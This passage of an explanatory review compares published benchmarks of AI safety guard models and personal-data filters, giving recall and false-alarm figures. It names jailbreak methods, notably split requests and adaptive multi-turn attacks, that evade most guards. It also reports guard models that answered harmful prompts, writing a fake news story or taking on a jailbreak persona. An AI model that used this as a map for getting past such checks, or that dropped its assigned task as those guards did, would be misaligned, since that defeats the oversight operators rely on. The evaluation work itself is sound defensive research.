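Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When asked for a sample fake news story for a journalism class, Granite wrote one. Nemotron adopted a lawless persona when given a well-known type of jailbreak that assigns one. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. The guards probably did this because they started out as general chat models and their safety training did not fully stop them from answering prompts.

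The study treats this as worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text. In most deployments, though, software checks the guard's output for a label, and the user never sees the rest. The more practical danger lies in how that software handles output with no label.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and labeled 12.5% safe. For the remaining 38% or so, it presumably produced outputs that the test software could not read as a verdict. If an operator's system lets a prompt through when the verdict is missing, this guard misses half of the harmful prompts. If the system blocks such prompts instead, the guard misses one in eight, but the share of harmless prompts it stops rises from about 26% to 34%.

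Some of these failures may come from the test set-up. The study used its own instructions for each model and cut outputs off at 128 tokens. When it ran five of the models with seven prompt templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Wang and colleagues tried 203 prompt injections on several guards built from language models. None made a guard abandon its classification task, but the guards were only modestly successful at flagging the injections.

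### False alarms and the definition of harm

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports a larger test, of 14 open models on 79,331 texts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 84.0%, followed by Nemotron at 77.3% and WildGuard at 73.8%. Recall was 33.3% for Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and 24.9% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Model size had no clear relationship with recall.

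Despite its size, this test provides little evidence about jailbreaks. About 85% of the texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text fragments with automatic toxicity scores. Only 257 come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests. The better guards caught nearly all of those, except for the overall leader, Qwen3Guard, which caught all 103 HarmBench requests but only 54.5% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. WildGuard and several others caught all 154.

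The toxicity labels are also uncertain. Harsh and colleagues counted a fragment as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. That score averages the toxicity of the fragment and of the text that followed it, but they tested the guards on prompts only, so some misses may be cases where the offensive part came later. When they raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92%, although its decisions stayed the same.

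Qwen3Guard's top ranking also depends on how its third label, "controversial", is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted controversial texts as flagged, which gave 84.0% recall, but the precision and recall together imply that the guard also flagged about 46% of the harmless texts. If controversial texts pass instead, recall falls to 46.8%, which would rank tenth, and the false positive rate falls to about 7%. The same calculation gives gpt-oss-safeguard a false positive rate of about 7%, but its recall is only 24.9%. Qwen3Guard is therefore still clearly ahead at a similar false positive rate, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures. These rates are based on the paper's results table. Its error chart shows higher false positive rates for every model except Qwen3Guard.

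Harsh and colleagues argue that recall matters most because a miss is worse than a false alarm. That may be right for some services, but few could run a guard that stops 46% of harmless messages. The rate would almost certainly be lower on ordinary traffic, because about 79% of the harmless fragments in the test have toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cutoff.

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a better idea of false alarms on everyday prompts. Unit 42 tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name, before 10 March 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level and used the same underlying language model on all three platforms. The 1,000 harmless prompts were everyday questions, code reviews, maths problems and image descriptions. The 123 harmful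 prompts were jailbreaks from JailbreakBench that had already worked on a model.

| | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (92%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, and blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews. All six of Platform 2's false alarms were code reviews, so a software company using it would probably see a false alarm rate above 0.6%. Strict settings evidently don't guarantee high recall, since Platform 1 missed nearly half the jailbreaks at its strictest setting.

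Platform 2, a commercial product rather than a research model, had one of the best results in any of these tests. But the jailbreaks were public, so the platforms' developers could have used them to build the filters. Unit 42's parent company also sells AI security products. The platforms are anonymous, so nobody can repeat the test or use it to choose between them.

### Results by kind of attack

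A single recall figure can hide near-perfect detection of one kind of jailbreak and near-total failure on another. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine attack methods. The table shows the share of prompts that four input guardrails caught. Llama Guard here is Meta's original version, and Prompt Guard is Meta's small classifier for jailbreaks and injections. GuardReasoner writes out step-by-step reasoning before giving a verdict.

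| Kind of attack | Prompts | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 1,000 | 44% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Text optimised by a program (GCG) | 100 | 61% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Readable text optimised by a program (AutoDAN) | 100 | 52% | 58% | 98% | 99% |
| Prompts written by another model (TAP) | 100 | 54% | 6% | 94% | 93% |
| Machine variations on known templates (LLM-Fuzzer) | 100 | 32% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
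| Requests broken into parts (DrAttack) | 100 | 16% | 6% | 50% | 64% |
| Harmful questions in Bengali (MultiJail) | 315 | 5% | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| Prepared multi-turn conversations (ActorAttack) | 600 | 3% | under 1% | 24% | 26% |
| Adaptive multi-turn conversations (X-Teaming) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Average of the nine | | 30% | 40% | 65% | 72% |

Prompt Guard caught every jailbreak in the largest set, which consists of templates that have circulated for years. It caught 6% of those newly written by another model, which lack such recognisable features. WildGuard and GuardReasoner did well on both sets. Their recall dropped when the attack split the request up, and fell almost to zero when the attacking program spread it over several turns and adjusted its approach after each one.

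Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that judge the model's answer along with the conversation. X-Teaming still succeeded in 95% or 96% of attempts. Those versions did much better on the prepared conversations, letting through between 11% and 22%. X-Teaming's ability to adapt seems to account for most of the difficulty, though the two attacks differ in other ways too.

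The averages weight all methods equally, but real attacks would not be evenly split among them. They are also a poor measure of the harm that reaches users. Even without a guardrail, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the protected model in these tests, gave a fully harmful answer in only 4.4% of attempts with the Bengali questions, so most of the prompts missed there did not lead to one. Across all nine methods, adding GuardReasoner's input version reduced successful attacks from 23.7% to 13.5%, though it prevented none with X-Teaming. Its recall was 72%, but it prevented only about 43% of successful attacks, because many of the prompts it caught would have failed anyway.

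False alarms were common among the stronger guardrails. WildGuard's input version wrongly flagged more than 10% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and one version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1%. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the worst of the 13 set-ups flagged 8.3%.

### Specialised filters and general models

Neither of the two large tests of open guards included the obvious alternative of asking a capable general-purpose model whether the prompt is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the French organisation CeSIA, reports that this simple method beat the specialised products its researchers tested. The title refers to an older idea in AI research that general methods backed by more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

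The BELLS benchmark starts from 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. It adds more than 5,000 disguised versions, made using encodings, fictional stories and rewriting by another model. The prompts were used to test specialised filters such as Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, and general models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The general models received only a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The main tests took place in January and February 2025.

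The specialised filters LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard did well on elaborate fictional jailbreaks but caught no prompts written in two simple encodings. Some filters reacted to the jailbreak template alone, and would flag even a request for a hot chocolate recipe written in that template. No system caught more than 80% of prompts in every category of harm.

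Part of this contrast comes from the test's design. Prompt Guard's developers built it to detect jailbreaks and injections, so its failure on plain requests is more a reason not to use it alone than evidence that it does its own job badly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* replies that a filter in real use has to deal with every kind of threat. That is a reasonable demand of a complete system, but an operator can combine filters. The benchmark's overall score gives half its weight to false alarms on plain harmless prompts and a quarter each to detecting plain and disguised harmful ones. It leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so the hot chocolate error doesn't lower a filter's score.

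The finding also depends on which general model acts as judge. The small prompted judge in Fomin's tests caught fewer plain harmful requests than LlamaGuard did. The BELLS researchers could not test any of Meta's general Llama models because these failed to answer the classification question more than half the time. The finding is best supported for large, capable models, which are also the most expensive to run on every prompt. In a preliminary trial on 100 prompts, a vote among three such models had a detection rate of 94%, compared with 90% for the best single model.

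How a model labels a prompt can also differ from how it responds. The researchers found the two inconsistent on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. In many of these cases, the model labelled the prompt harmful and answered it anyway. Asking a model to classify a prompt before answering it can therefore add protection, even when the same model does both.

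Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) covers newer models and includes both approaches. The benchmarking company tested specialised guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general gpt-oss models on 7,232 public prompts. It reports recall separately from specificity, the share of safe prompts that a guard allows (one minus the false positive rate). This is the right way to present the trade-off, and the company also publishes the exact instructions it gave each model. It found no single best guardrail, as models tended either to catch more unsafe prompts or to block fewer safe ones.

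The test is not mainly about jailbreaks. Of its prompts, 5,083 come from ToxicChat, a record of real chatbot use in which only about 7% of messages are toxic. Another 450 come from XSTest, which checks whether a guard wrongly flags innocent questions that contain alarming words. The remaining 1,699 come from WildGuardTest, whose publisher also makes WildGuard, one of the guards in the comparison. Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent, but carried it out in partnership with NVIDIA, which also has several guards in the comparison.

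The instructions may also have favoured some models over others. The testers wrote one broad policy and gave it to every guard that accepts a policy. It covered more than the four kinds of harm that Google says ShieldGemma detects, so ShieldGemma's task was harder than its developers intended.

### A 96% result on jailbreaks

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard with 8 billion parameters and one of the highest recall figures for jailbreaks. ARBITER writes a short argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares the two before deciding. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised requests, it caught 96.15% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones. AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful prompts on the same test but flagged 31% of the harmless ones.

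This is good evidence that a guard can reach high recall on disguised prompts without flagging everything that resembles a jailbreak. The harmless prompts in WildJailbreak are disguised too, so a guard that reacted only to the disguise would have done much worse on them. On XSTest, the same version of ARBITER had 97% recall and 4.8% false positives.

ARBITER's recall on WildJailbreak is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Islam and colleagues call WildJailbreak out-of-domain because they trained this version of ARBITER on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. But six of the eight people who created WildGuardMix also worked on WildJailbreak, and both datasets appeared in 2024, so they may well share methods and style. ARBITER's recall was higher on WildJailbreak than on the test portion of WildGuardMix, where it was 86.3%.

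Results were less even on AEGIS2.0, an outside safety dataset from NVIDIA, where this version caught 92.2% of unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 38.5% of safe ones. Some of those false alarms may reflect different rules about what is unsafe, since a version that Islam and colleagues trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged only 13.5%. An operator whose rules differ from both sets could see either result.

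ARBITER's 99.2% precision on WildJailbreak would fall in normal traffic if its error rates stayed the same, because most normal prompts are harmless. The published rates imply that the test contains nine or ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. ARBITER is also slow because it writes out arguments. It took 0.66 seconds per prompt on one high-end processor, ten times as long as a comparable guard that gives its verdict directly.

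### Which figures can be compared

A comparison of two guards is fair when both classified the same prompts under the same rules and had similar false-positive rates. Results from different tests rarely meet these conditions, even for the same guard.

WildGuard, for example, scored differently in two tests that used jailbreaks from the same online collection. It caught 97% of them in Wang and colleagues' test. In Young's, it caught about 84% of the harmful public prompts, most of which were jailbreaks of this kind. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used jailbreaks attached to a forbidden question, while some jailbreak prompts only tell the model to drop its rules and ask for nothing harmful. Many of the 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong in Young's study were role-play jailbreaks. Letting through a jailbreak that asks for nothing harmful is a miss if the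 policy forbids jailbreaks as such, but not if it forbids only requests for harmful content.

Results for LlamaGuard 3 agree more closely. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of harmful prompts in Young's study, and LlamaGuard 3 caught 29% of jailbreaks in Fomin's. The two tests used different mixes of prompts, but both suggest that operators should not rely on this model alone to stop jailbreaks.

The table below summarizes the main results. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from others in the same source, and a dash marks one that the source does not state as a number. For tests that covered many guards, the table includes only those discussed above.

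| Test and guard | Date | Prompt type | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young: Qwen3Guard-8B | 2025 | 935 harmful prompts, mostly public jailbreaks | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| Young: Qwen3Guard-8B | 2025 | 135 of the above, newly written | 29–36%* | – |
| Young: Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 2025 | 935 harmful prompts, mostly public jailbreaks | 49.9% | 34.3%, including missing verdicts |
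| Young: Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 2025 | 135 of the above, newly written | 46–53%* | – |
| Wang and colleagues: WildGuard, input version | 2025 | Nine methods of jailbreak | 65% on average, from 2% to 100% | Over 10% on harmless look-alikes |
| Wang and colleagues: GuardReasoner, input version | 2025 | Nine methods of jailbreak | 72% on average, from 4% to 100% | – |
| *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*: specialised filters | Early 2025 | Plain and disguised requests | –, but 0% for some filters in some categories | – |
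| *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*: vote of three general models | 2025 | 100 harmful and harmless prompts | 94% | – |
| Unit 42: Platform 1 | Early 2025 | 123 public jailbreaks that had worked before | 53% | 0.1% |
| Unit 42: Platform 2 | Early 2025 | Same | 91% | 0.6% |
| Unit 42: Platform 3 | Early 2025 | Same | 92% | 13.1% |
| Harsh and colleagues: Qwen3Guard-4B, "controversial" flagged | 2026 | Mostly toxic text, few requests | 84.0% | 46%* |
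| Harsh and colleagues: Qwen3Guard-4B, "controversial" passed | 2026 | Same | 46.8% | 7%* |
| Harsh and colleagues: gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 2026 | Same | 24.9% | 7%* |
| Artificial Analysis: specialised and general models | 2026 | Public prompts, mostly real chatbot messages | – (charts) | – (charts) |
| Islam and colleagues: ARBITER | 2026 | WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 96.2% | 7.6% |
| Islam and colleagues: AprielGuard | 2026 | Same | 96% | 31% |

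## Why personal-data filters miss indirect identifiers, and how often

A guardrail that screens for personal data has to find and mask the words and numbers that could identify someone, whereas one that screens for harmful requests judges the prompt as a whole. In the caseworker's note, the guardrail masked the direct identifiers but left the indirect ones. Filters of every common design make this mistake, some far more often than others.

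### How a filter finds personal data

Developers often add a checksum to pattern rules. For example, a fixed formula determines the last digit of a payment card number from the other digits, so software can reject about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Patterns and checksums work only on identifiers with a standard layout. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a system for removing identifiers from clinical notes, reports that patterns alone found 56% of ID numbers, a trained model found 90%, and the two together found 91%.

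Small changes in writing can make a named-entity recogniser miss a name. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, studied Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft that combines pattern matching with entity recognition. In their examples, Presidio detects the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

The OpenAI Privacy Filter, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, is a token classifier, meaning that it labels every token of a text in a single pass. It masks eight categories of data. For each token it computes 33 scores. One is for "nothing to mask", and each category has four, for a token that begins an item, continues it, ends it or is the whole item. A search procedure then picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, in which, for example,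 an item cannot end before it begins. Operators can adjust the search to mask more text, which favours recall, or less, which favours precision.

An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to list the personal data in a text. The prompt can name any type of data, including types that no pattern describes.

All four methods output a list of spans (stretches of text), usually with a type for each. The system then masks those spans. A filter may use the surrounding words to decide whether a span is personal data, but its output doesn't indicate how many people the remaining text could describe.

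### When harmless details combine

Suppose someone in a city of 500,000 people asks a chatbot for advice about a neighbour, and mentions that the neighbour is a vet, has twins and lives in a particular suburb. The shares below are invented.

| Detail | Share of people it fits | People who fit every detail so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | – | 500,000 |
| Is a vet | 1 in 2,000 | 250 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 5 |
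| Lives in the suburb | 1 in 5 | 1 |

Separately, the three details fit 250, 10,000 and 100,000 people in the city, but only one person fits all three. A filter that checks each detail by itself would reasonably let them all through.

The example also shows that the benefit of masking a detail depends on the other details in the text. Masking the suburb leaves five candidates, masking the twins leaves 50, and masking the occupation leaves 2,000. The multiplication assumes that the details are unrelated, which is rarely quite true. If vets tend to live in that suburb, more than one person will fit. The result is also an average, so a real city could have two or three such people.

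*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) cites estimates that gender, date of birth and zip code together identify between 63% and 87% of people in the United States. It also notes that a date of birth alone can identify someone in a small group. A date of birth can therefore be a direct identifier in a message about a school class and an indirect one in a message about a city.

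Even a full name can get through a filter that checks each word separately. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines the European Commission's measures for anonymising Google search data before other companies receive it. The measures include a name detector and an allowlist of terms that may stay in the data. A search of the Irish dataset for "my name" returned hundreds of queries with full names that had passed both checks. The allowlist contained the individual words in these names, though not the full names. The same search of the Spanish data returned several thousand queries with a first name and two surnames, a combination few people share.

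Some identifying details are only implied, so a filter has no phrase to detect. A message about waiting for a visa renewal implies that the writer is not a citizen, but it may contain no phrase that a filter would label as citizenship. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which tests filters on Malaysian data, reports that indirect identifiers were generally more exposed than direct ones for this reason. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on texts that stated details plainly, stated them in unusual forms or only implied them. None did well on the implied details, and on average the tools reduced the share of people a language model could re-identify only from 32% to 28%.

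### What the label list leaves out

A filter with a fixed list of categories cannot flag anything outside that list. The OpenAI Privacy Filter covers names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for occupation, family, health, religion or employer. In the caseworker's note, the filter might mask the village as a location, but the bus route and the brother's death match none of its categories.

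This is partly deliberate. De Bourcy and colleagues explain that the model's training prioritizes personal identifiers and often preserves context not strongly linked to a person. They warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity. An operator with a different policy has to retrain the model, because it does not accept new categories at run time. *RedactionBench* (2026) notes the same restriction in three other token classifiers.

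The effect is clearest for occupations. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports a test on hospital notes that contained only 31 mentions of a profession. OpenAI's detector and DEDUCE, an existing tool for Belgian notes, found none of them, as expected of filters with no category for professions. MedDeID's own model, which has that category, found 72.7%, though this figure is approximate because the sample is small.

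A filter's recall can also be zero because of how testers match categories. *TIDE 2.0* reports that six general filters found none of the doctors' names in two sets of clinical notes. The filters had a single category for people, while the test required separate labels for doctors and patients. With the two labels combined, the filters found between 40% and 82% of the names. It therefore helps to check whether a filter could have given the right label before relying on its recall figure for a category.

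Krčo and colleagues also ran the same anonymising method with different lists of details to remove. In the easiest setting, 2% of people remained re-identifiable when the list exactly matched the details in the texts, compared with 56% when the list came from Presidio. The 2% result is hard to reproduce in practice because an operator rarely knows in advance which details will matter.

### Format, context and language

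A filter can have a category for a type of data and still miss instances of it. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model on 32 benchmarks, finds that data with a regular format is easier to detect. Email addresses were easiest, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, postal addresses and names. Most indirect identifiers have even less of a format than names. *DP-IPI* (2026), which covers clinical text, gives examples such as marital status, criminal history and the circumstances of an event. It describes these as hard to define and detect because people express them in complex ways and each kind is rare.

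Filters can miss even direct identifiers when they are partial or altered. De Bourcy and colleagues tested the OpenAI Privacy Filter on personal data in unusual formats. The filter found 67% of items with digits written as words and 63% of items with irregular spacing, but 91% of items with characters swapped for similar-looking ones. People often write phone numbers with odd spacing, so these misses can happen when no one is trying to hide anything.

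Filters also rely heavily on surrounding text that explains what a number is. In another test, the same model found 32% of phone numbers that appeared alone, 57% of those followed by an explanation and 92% of those with the explanation first. Across all categories, recall in the same three conditions was 58%, 71% and 86%. In long texts where the explanation came first, recall fell as the number got further from it. In a conversation, the explanation and the number can be in different messages, and many systems mask one message at a time. *CAMP* (2026) lists four such systems, including Presidio.

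A filter may also need to link details to the right people. The ferry accident helps to identify the housing client only because the victim was her brother. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find personal data in invented texts and assign each item to the right person. On the most crowded texts, which described 7.5 people on average, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of 0.945 for finding the items but only 0.658 when it also had to give the right person and type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped much less, from 0.948 to 0.910.

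Filters usually perform worse outside English. On short sentences that explained the data before giving it, the OpenAI Privacy Filter had 96% recall in English and 72% to 82% in 11 other languages. The true gap may be smaller, because another table in the model card lists 86% for what appears to be the same English test, with no explanation for the difference.

### REDACT: five detectors on the same records

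*REDACT*, by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow (2026), is the most detailed test of these weaknesses. The researchers had a language model write 13,427 records containing fictional personal data. The records include emails, support tickets, chat transcripts and log entries in 25 languages, and contain 324,078 labelled items of 51 types.

The researchers varied nine properties of the records, including language, length, subject and how close together the personal details were. Covering every combination would have taken almost 10.9 million records, so they planned the set to include every pair of values at least once, such as Hindi with a log entry. After they removed faulty records and near-duplicates, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

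Each item also has a sensitivity label. The high tier covers date of birth, religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership and crime. The medium tier covers most direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers. The low tier covers indirect identifiers, including city, nationality, job title, gender, marital status and employer.

Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. GLiNER in the table is an entity recogniser that lets the user choose which types to look for. The researchers give low-tier recall only for Presidio, but report that the other four detectors did best on the high tier, so each one's high-tier recall is an upper limit on its low-tier recall.

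| Detector | Overall F1 | Recall, high tier | Recall, low tier (indirect identifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% | 23% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% | at most 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% | at most 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% | at most 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% | at most 77% |

Even the best detector therefore missed at least 23% of the indirect identifiers, although the texts stated them outright. Presidio missed 77%. Its recall on the high tier was only 7%, probably because facts such as a person's religion have no pattern to match. The OpenAI Privacy Filter's recall was 57%, but much of that came from its broad categories for account and ID numbers, and it still had difficulty with religion.

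The results also depend on how much of an identifier the text shows. Presidio found 23% of complete items but 2% of partial ones, such as initials with a surname or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio found 7% of obfuscated items, but this figure is harder to interpret. The category includes text distorted by scanning errors, which may still identify someone, and placeholders such as "[NAME]", which count as misses when they aren't flagged even though they no longer reveal anything.

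The scoring gives a detector credit if its span overlaps the correct one at all, even if part of a name stays visible. It gives no credit for an item that the detector finds but labels as the wrong type, even though a system that masks everything it finds would have hidden that item. A filter's masking could therefore be better or worse than the figures suggest.

The sensitivity labels are also open to dispute. Two people who checked 510 items agreed on sensitivity 90.5% of the time, but their kappa score was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. Three language models that graded the dataset also gave sensitivity their lowest average marks. Differences between tiers are therefore less certain than differences between detectors, which are large on every measure.

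All the text is synthetic, and Vats and colleagues have not shown that detectors would rank the same way on real records. They suggest that the language models may have done well on the high tier partly because generated text mentions religion and health in unusually clear words. Real users are more likely to mention these in passing.

For indirect identifiers, the main limitation is that *REDACT* scores each span separately. It can show that a detector missed a job title and a city, but not whether the two together would identify anyone. Calling such details low-sensitivity could mislead an operator, because the vet in the earlier example would be identifiable from a job, a family detail and a suburb.

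### Why recall per span flatters a filter

The average record in *REDACT* has 24.1 labelled items. One missed item can be enough to identify someone, so an operator needs to know how often a filter catches every item in a record. If a filter catches each of n items with the same probability r, and the misses are independent, the share of records with no misses is rⁿ. The table applies this to a record with 24 items.

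| Recall per item | Records with all 24 items caught |
|---|---|
| 77% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A filter with 95% recall, which would be an excellent result in most of these tests, leaves some personal data exposed in 71% of such records. It would need recall of about 99.8% to remove all personal data from 95% of them.

Misses are not independent. A filter that works poorly in Hindi may miss many items in Hindi records and few elsewhere, and more records would then be fully masked than the table shows. The count of 24 also overstates the number of separate facts, because *REDACT* labels every mention of an item and labels a full name both as a whole and as a first name and a surname. The calculation is an illustration, and an operator can replace it by counting fully masked records in a test.

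Recall per span also weights every item equally. Krčo and colleagues point out that a tool can score well by removing common details, such as gender, while missing a date of birth, which narrows the possibilities far more. Suppose a message about the vet also includes her name, phone number, email address, street address, passport number and bank account. A filter that masks only those six of the nine details has a recall of 67%, but the other three still identify her.

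*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) avoids part of this problem by reporting recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers. Low recall on direct identifiers is therefore a clear failure, whatever the recall on indirect ones. It also groups all mentions of the same person or thing, so a name that appears ten times does not count as ten successes. The separate figures still don't measure whether the remaining indirect identifiers are enough to single someone out.

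### When datasets disagree about labels

Recall can also change a lot when testers change what counts as a miss. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 77 public datasets to match. They then trained a small detector on the resulting 1.12 million examples. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

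The researchers tested the detector on AI4Privacy, a public dataset in eight languages, once with the original labels and once with their own. The detector's output was the same both times.

| Identifier | Recall, new labels | Recall, original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Passport number | 96.7% | 74.0% |
| Driver's licence number | 90.9% | 30.6% |
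| Tax number | 85.4% | 39.4% |
| Social security number | 92.3% | 23.7% |

Most of the difference comes from numbers without context. The original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. The new definition requires such evidence, so these examples no longer count as misses. Two newer language models reviewed a sample of the disputed cases and agreed with the new labels in about 70% of them. But in a real message, the code might well be a passport number. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to an operator who would rather mask a meaningless code than expose a passport number.

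The detector still compares well with larger ones. Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations in each category. Their detector then had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and 9 of 14 under the original ones, which it had not trained on. A filter using all 12 categories could therefore wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

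The researchers looked separately at credit card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels marked as positive. Their detector found all of these in English but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu, though it did better than NVIDIA's competing detector in both languages.

The 12 types are contact details, IP addresses and numbers that identify an account or a document. None of them is an indirect identifier in the usual sense. The study provides good evidence about detecting these types, but none about detecting occupations, places or family details.

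### What over-masking costs

Masking more text to reduce misses can also remove text that is not personal data. Zhou and colleagues show this with MathEd-PII, a dataset of 1,000 online maths tutoring sessions. The tutoring company had used Presidio, with some rules of its own, to remove personal data from 4,648 messages. The researchers used a language model to review the removals, with human checks on a sample, and found that in 65% of those messages some of the removed text was not personal data.

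Much of the text that the company's system wrongly redacted was mathematics. For example, it had replaced the decimal part of a division with a label for a driver's licence. When the researchers ran a standard version of Presidio on their reconstructed transcripts, it wrongly marked 3,386 pieces of text as dates, although the transcripts contained only three dates that counted as personal data. Its overall precision was 25% and its recall was 75%. Switching off date detection would stop most of these false alarms, but the filter would then miss every real date of birth.

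Gemini 3 Pro was much more precise. With a prompt that indicated which parts of a session were mostly mathematics, its precision was 89% and its recall 76%. It wrongly marked only 16 dates. But it did no better on indirect identifiers. The study does not report recall by type, but its counts and precision figures imply the values below.

| Type | Instances | Caught by Presidio | Caught by Gemini 3 Pro |
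|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,422 | 80% | 83% |
| Locations | 121 | 68% | 36% |
| Grade levels | 103 | 70% | 64% |
| Schools | 73 | 41% | 67% |
| Nationality, religious or political group | 25 | 72% | 48% |
| Ages | 8 | 0% | 88% |
| All except names | 330 | 61% | 54% |

Both systems caught at least 80% of names but little more than half of the indirect identifiers in the table. Names make up about 70% of the labelled items, so the overall recall figures mostly reflect names. A school and a grade level could narrow the search for a child to a few dozen pupils, and an age or nationality could narrow it further.

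The comparison probably favours Presidio. The researchers never had the original text, so they built their list of correct answers from what the company's version of Presidio had removed, plus 201 messages in which a language model found something Presidio had missed. The list omits anything that Presidio and the language model both missed, so the true recall of both systems in the table may be lower than shown. Like *REDACT*, the dataset scores each detail separately and does not test whether the details left in a message identify a student.

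### Which details does the task need?

A filter could mask more without ruining the answer if it could identify which details the answer depends on. *PII-Bench* focuses mainly on this problem. Each of its 2,842 test cases pairs a description of one or more invented people with a question, and labels the personal details needed to answer it. If the question is whether a candidate suits a research job, for instance, the filter should keep her education and work history and mask her phone number.

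Shen and colleagues compared three approaches on 200 descriptions. They scored privacy by the share of personal items masked, and usefulness by comparing the answers GPT-4o gave to the masked and original text.

| Approach | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mask all personal data | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Mask only what the question does not need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Selective masking kept most of the usefulness while hiding 83% of the items. Masking everything got a perfect privacy score, which suggests that the researchers used the correct labels instead of a model's guesses. If so, the last row shows what selective masking could achieve if a filter always correctly identified which details to keep.

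In early 2025, models were well behind people at choosing which personal details a question required. On descriptions of one person, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.627 on this task, compared with 0.951 for human testers, although it scored 0.914 at finding personal data. Having GPT-4o work through the problem several times and combining the results raised its score to 0.716. Giving it a list of the personal items to choose from raised it to 0.842, so the difficulty is partly in finding the details and partly in judging their relevance. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

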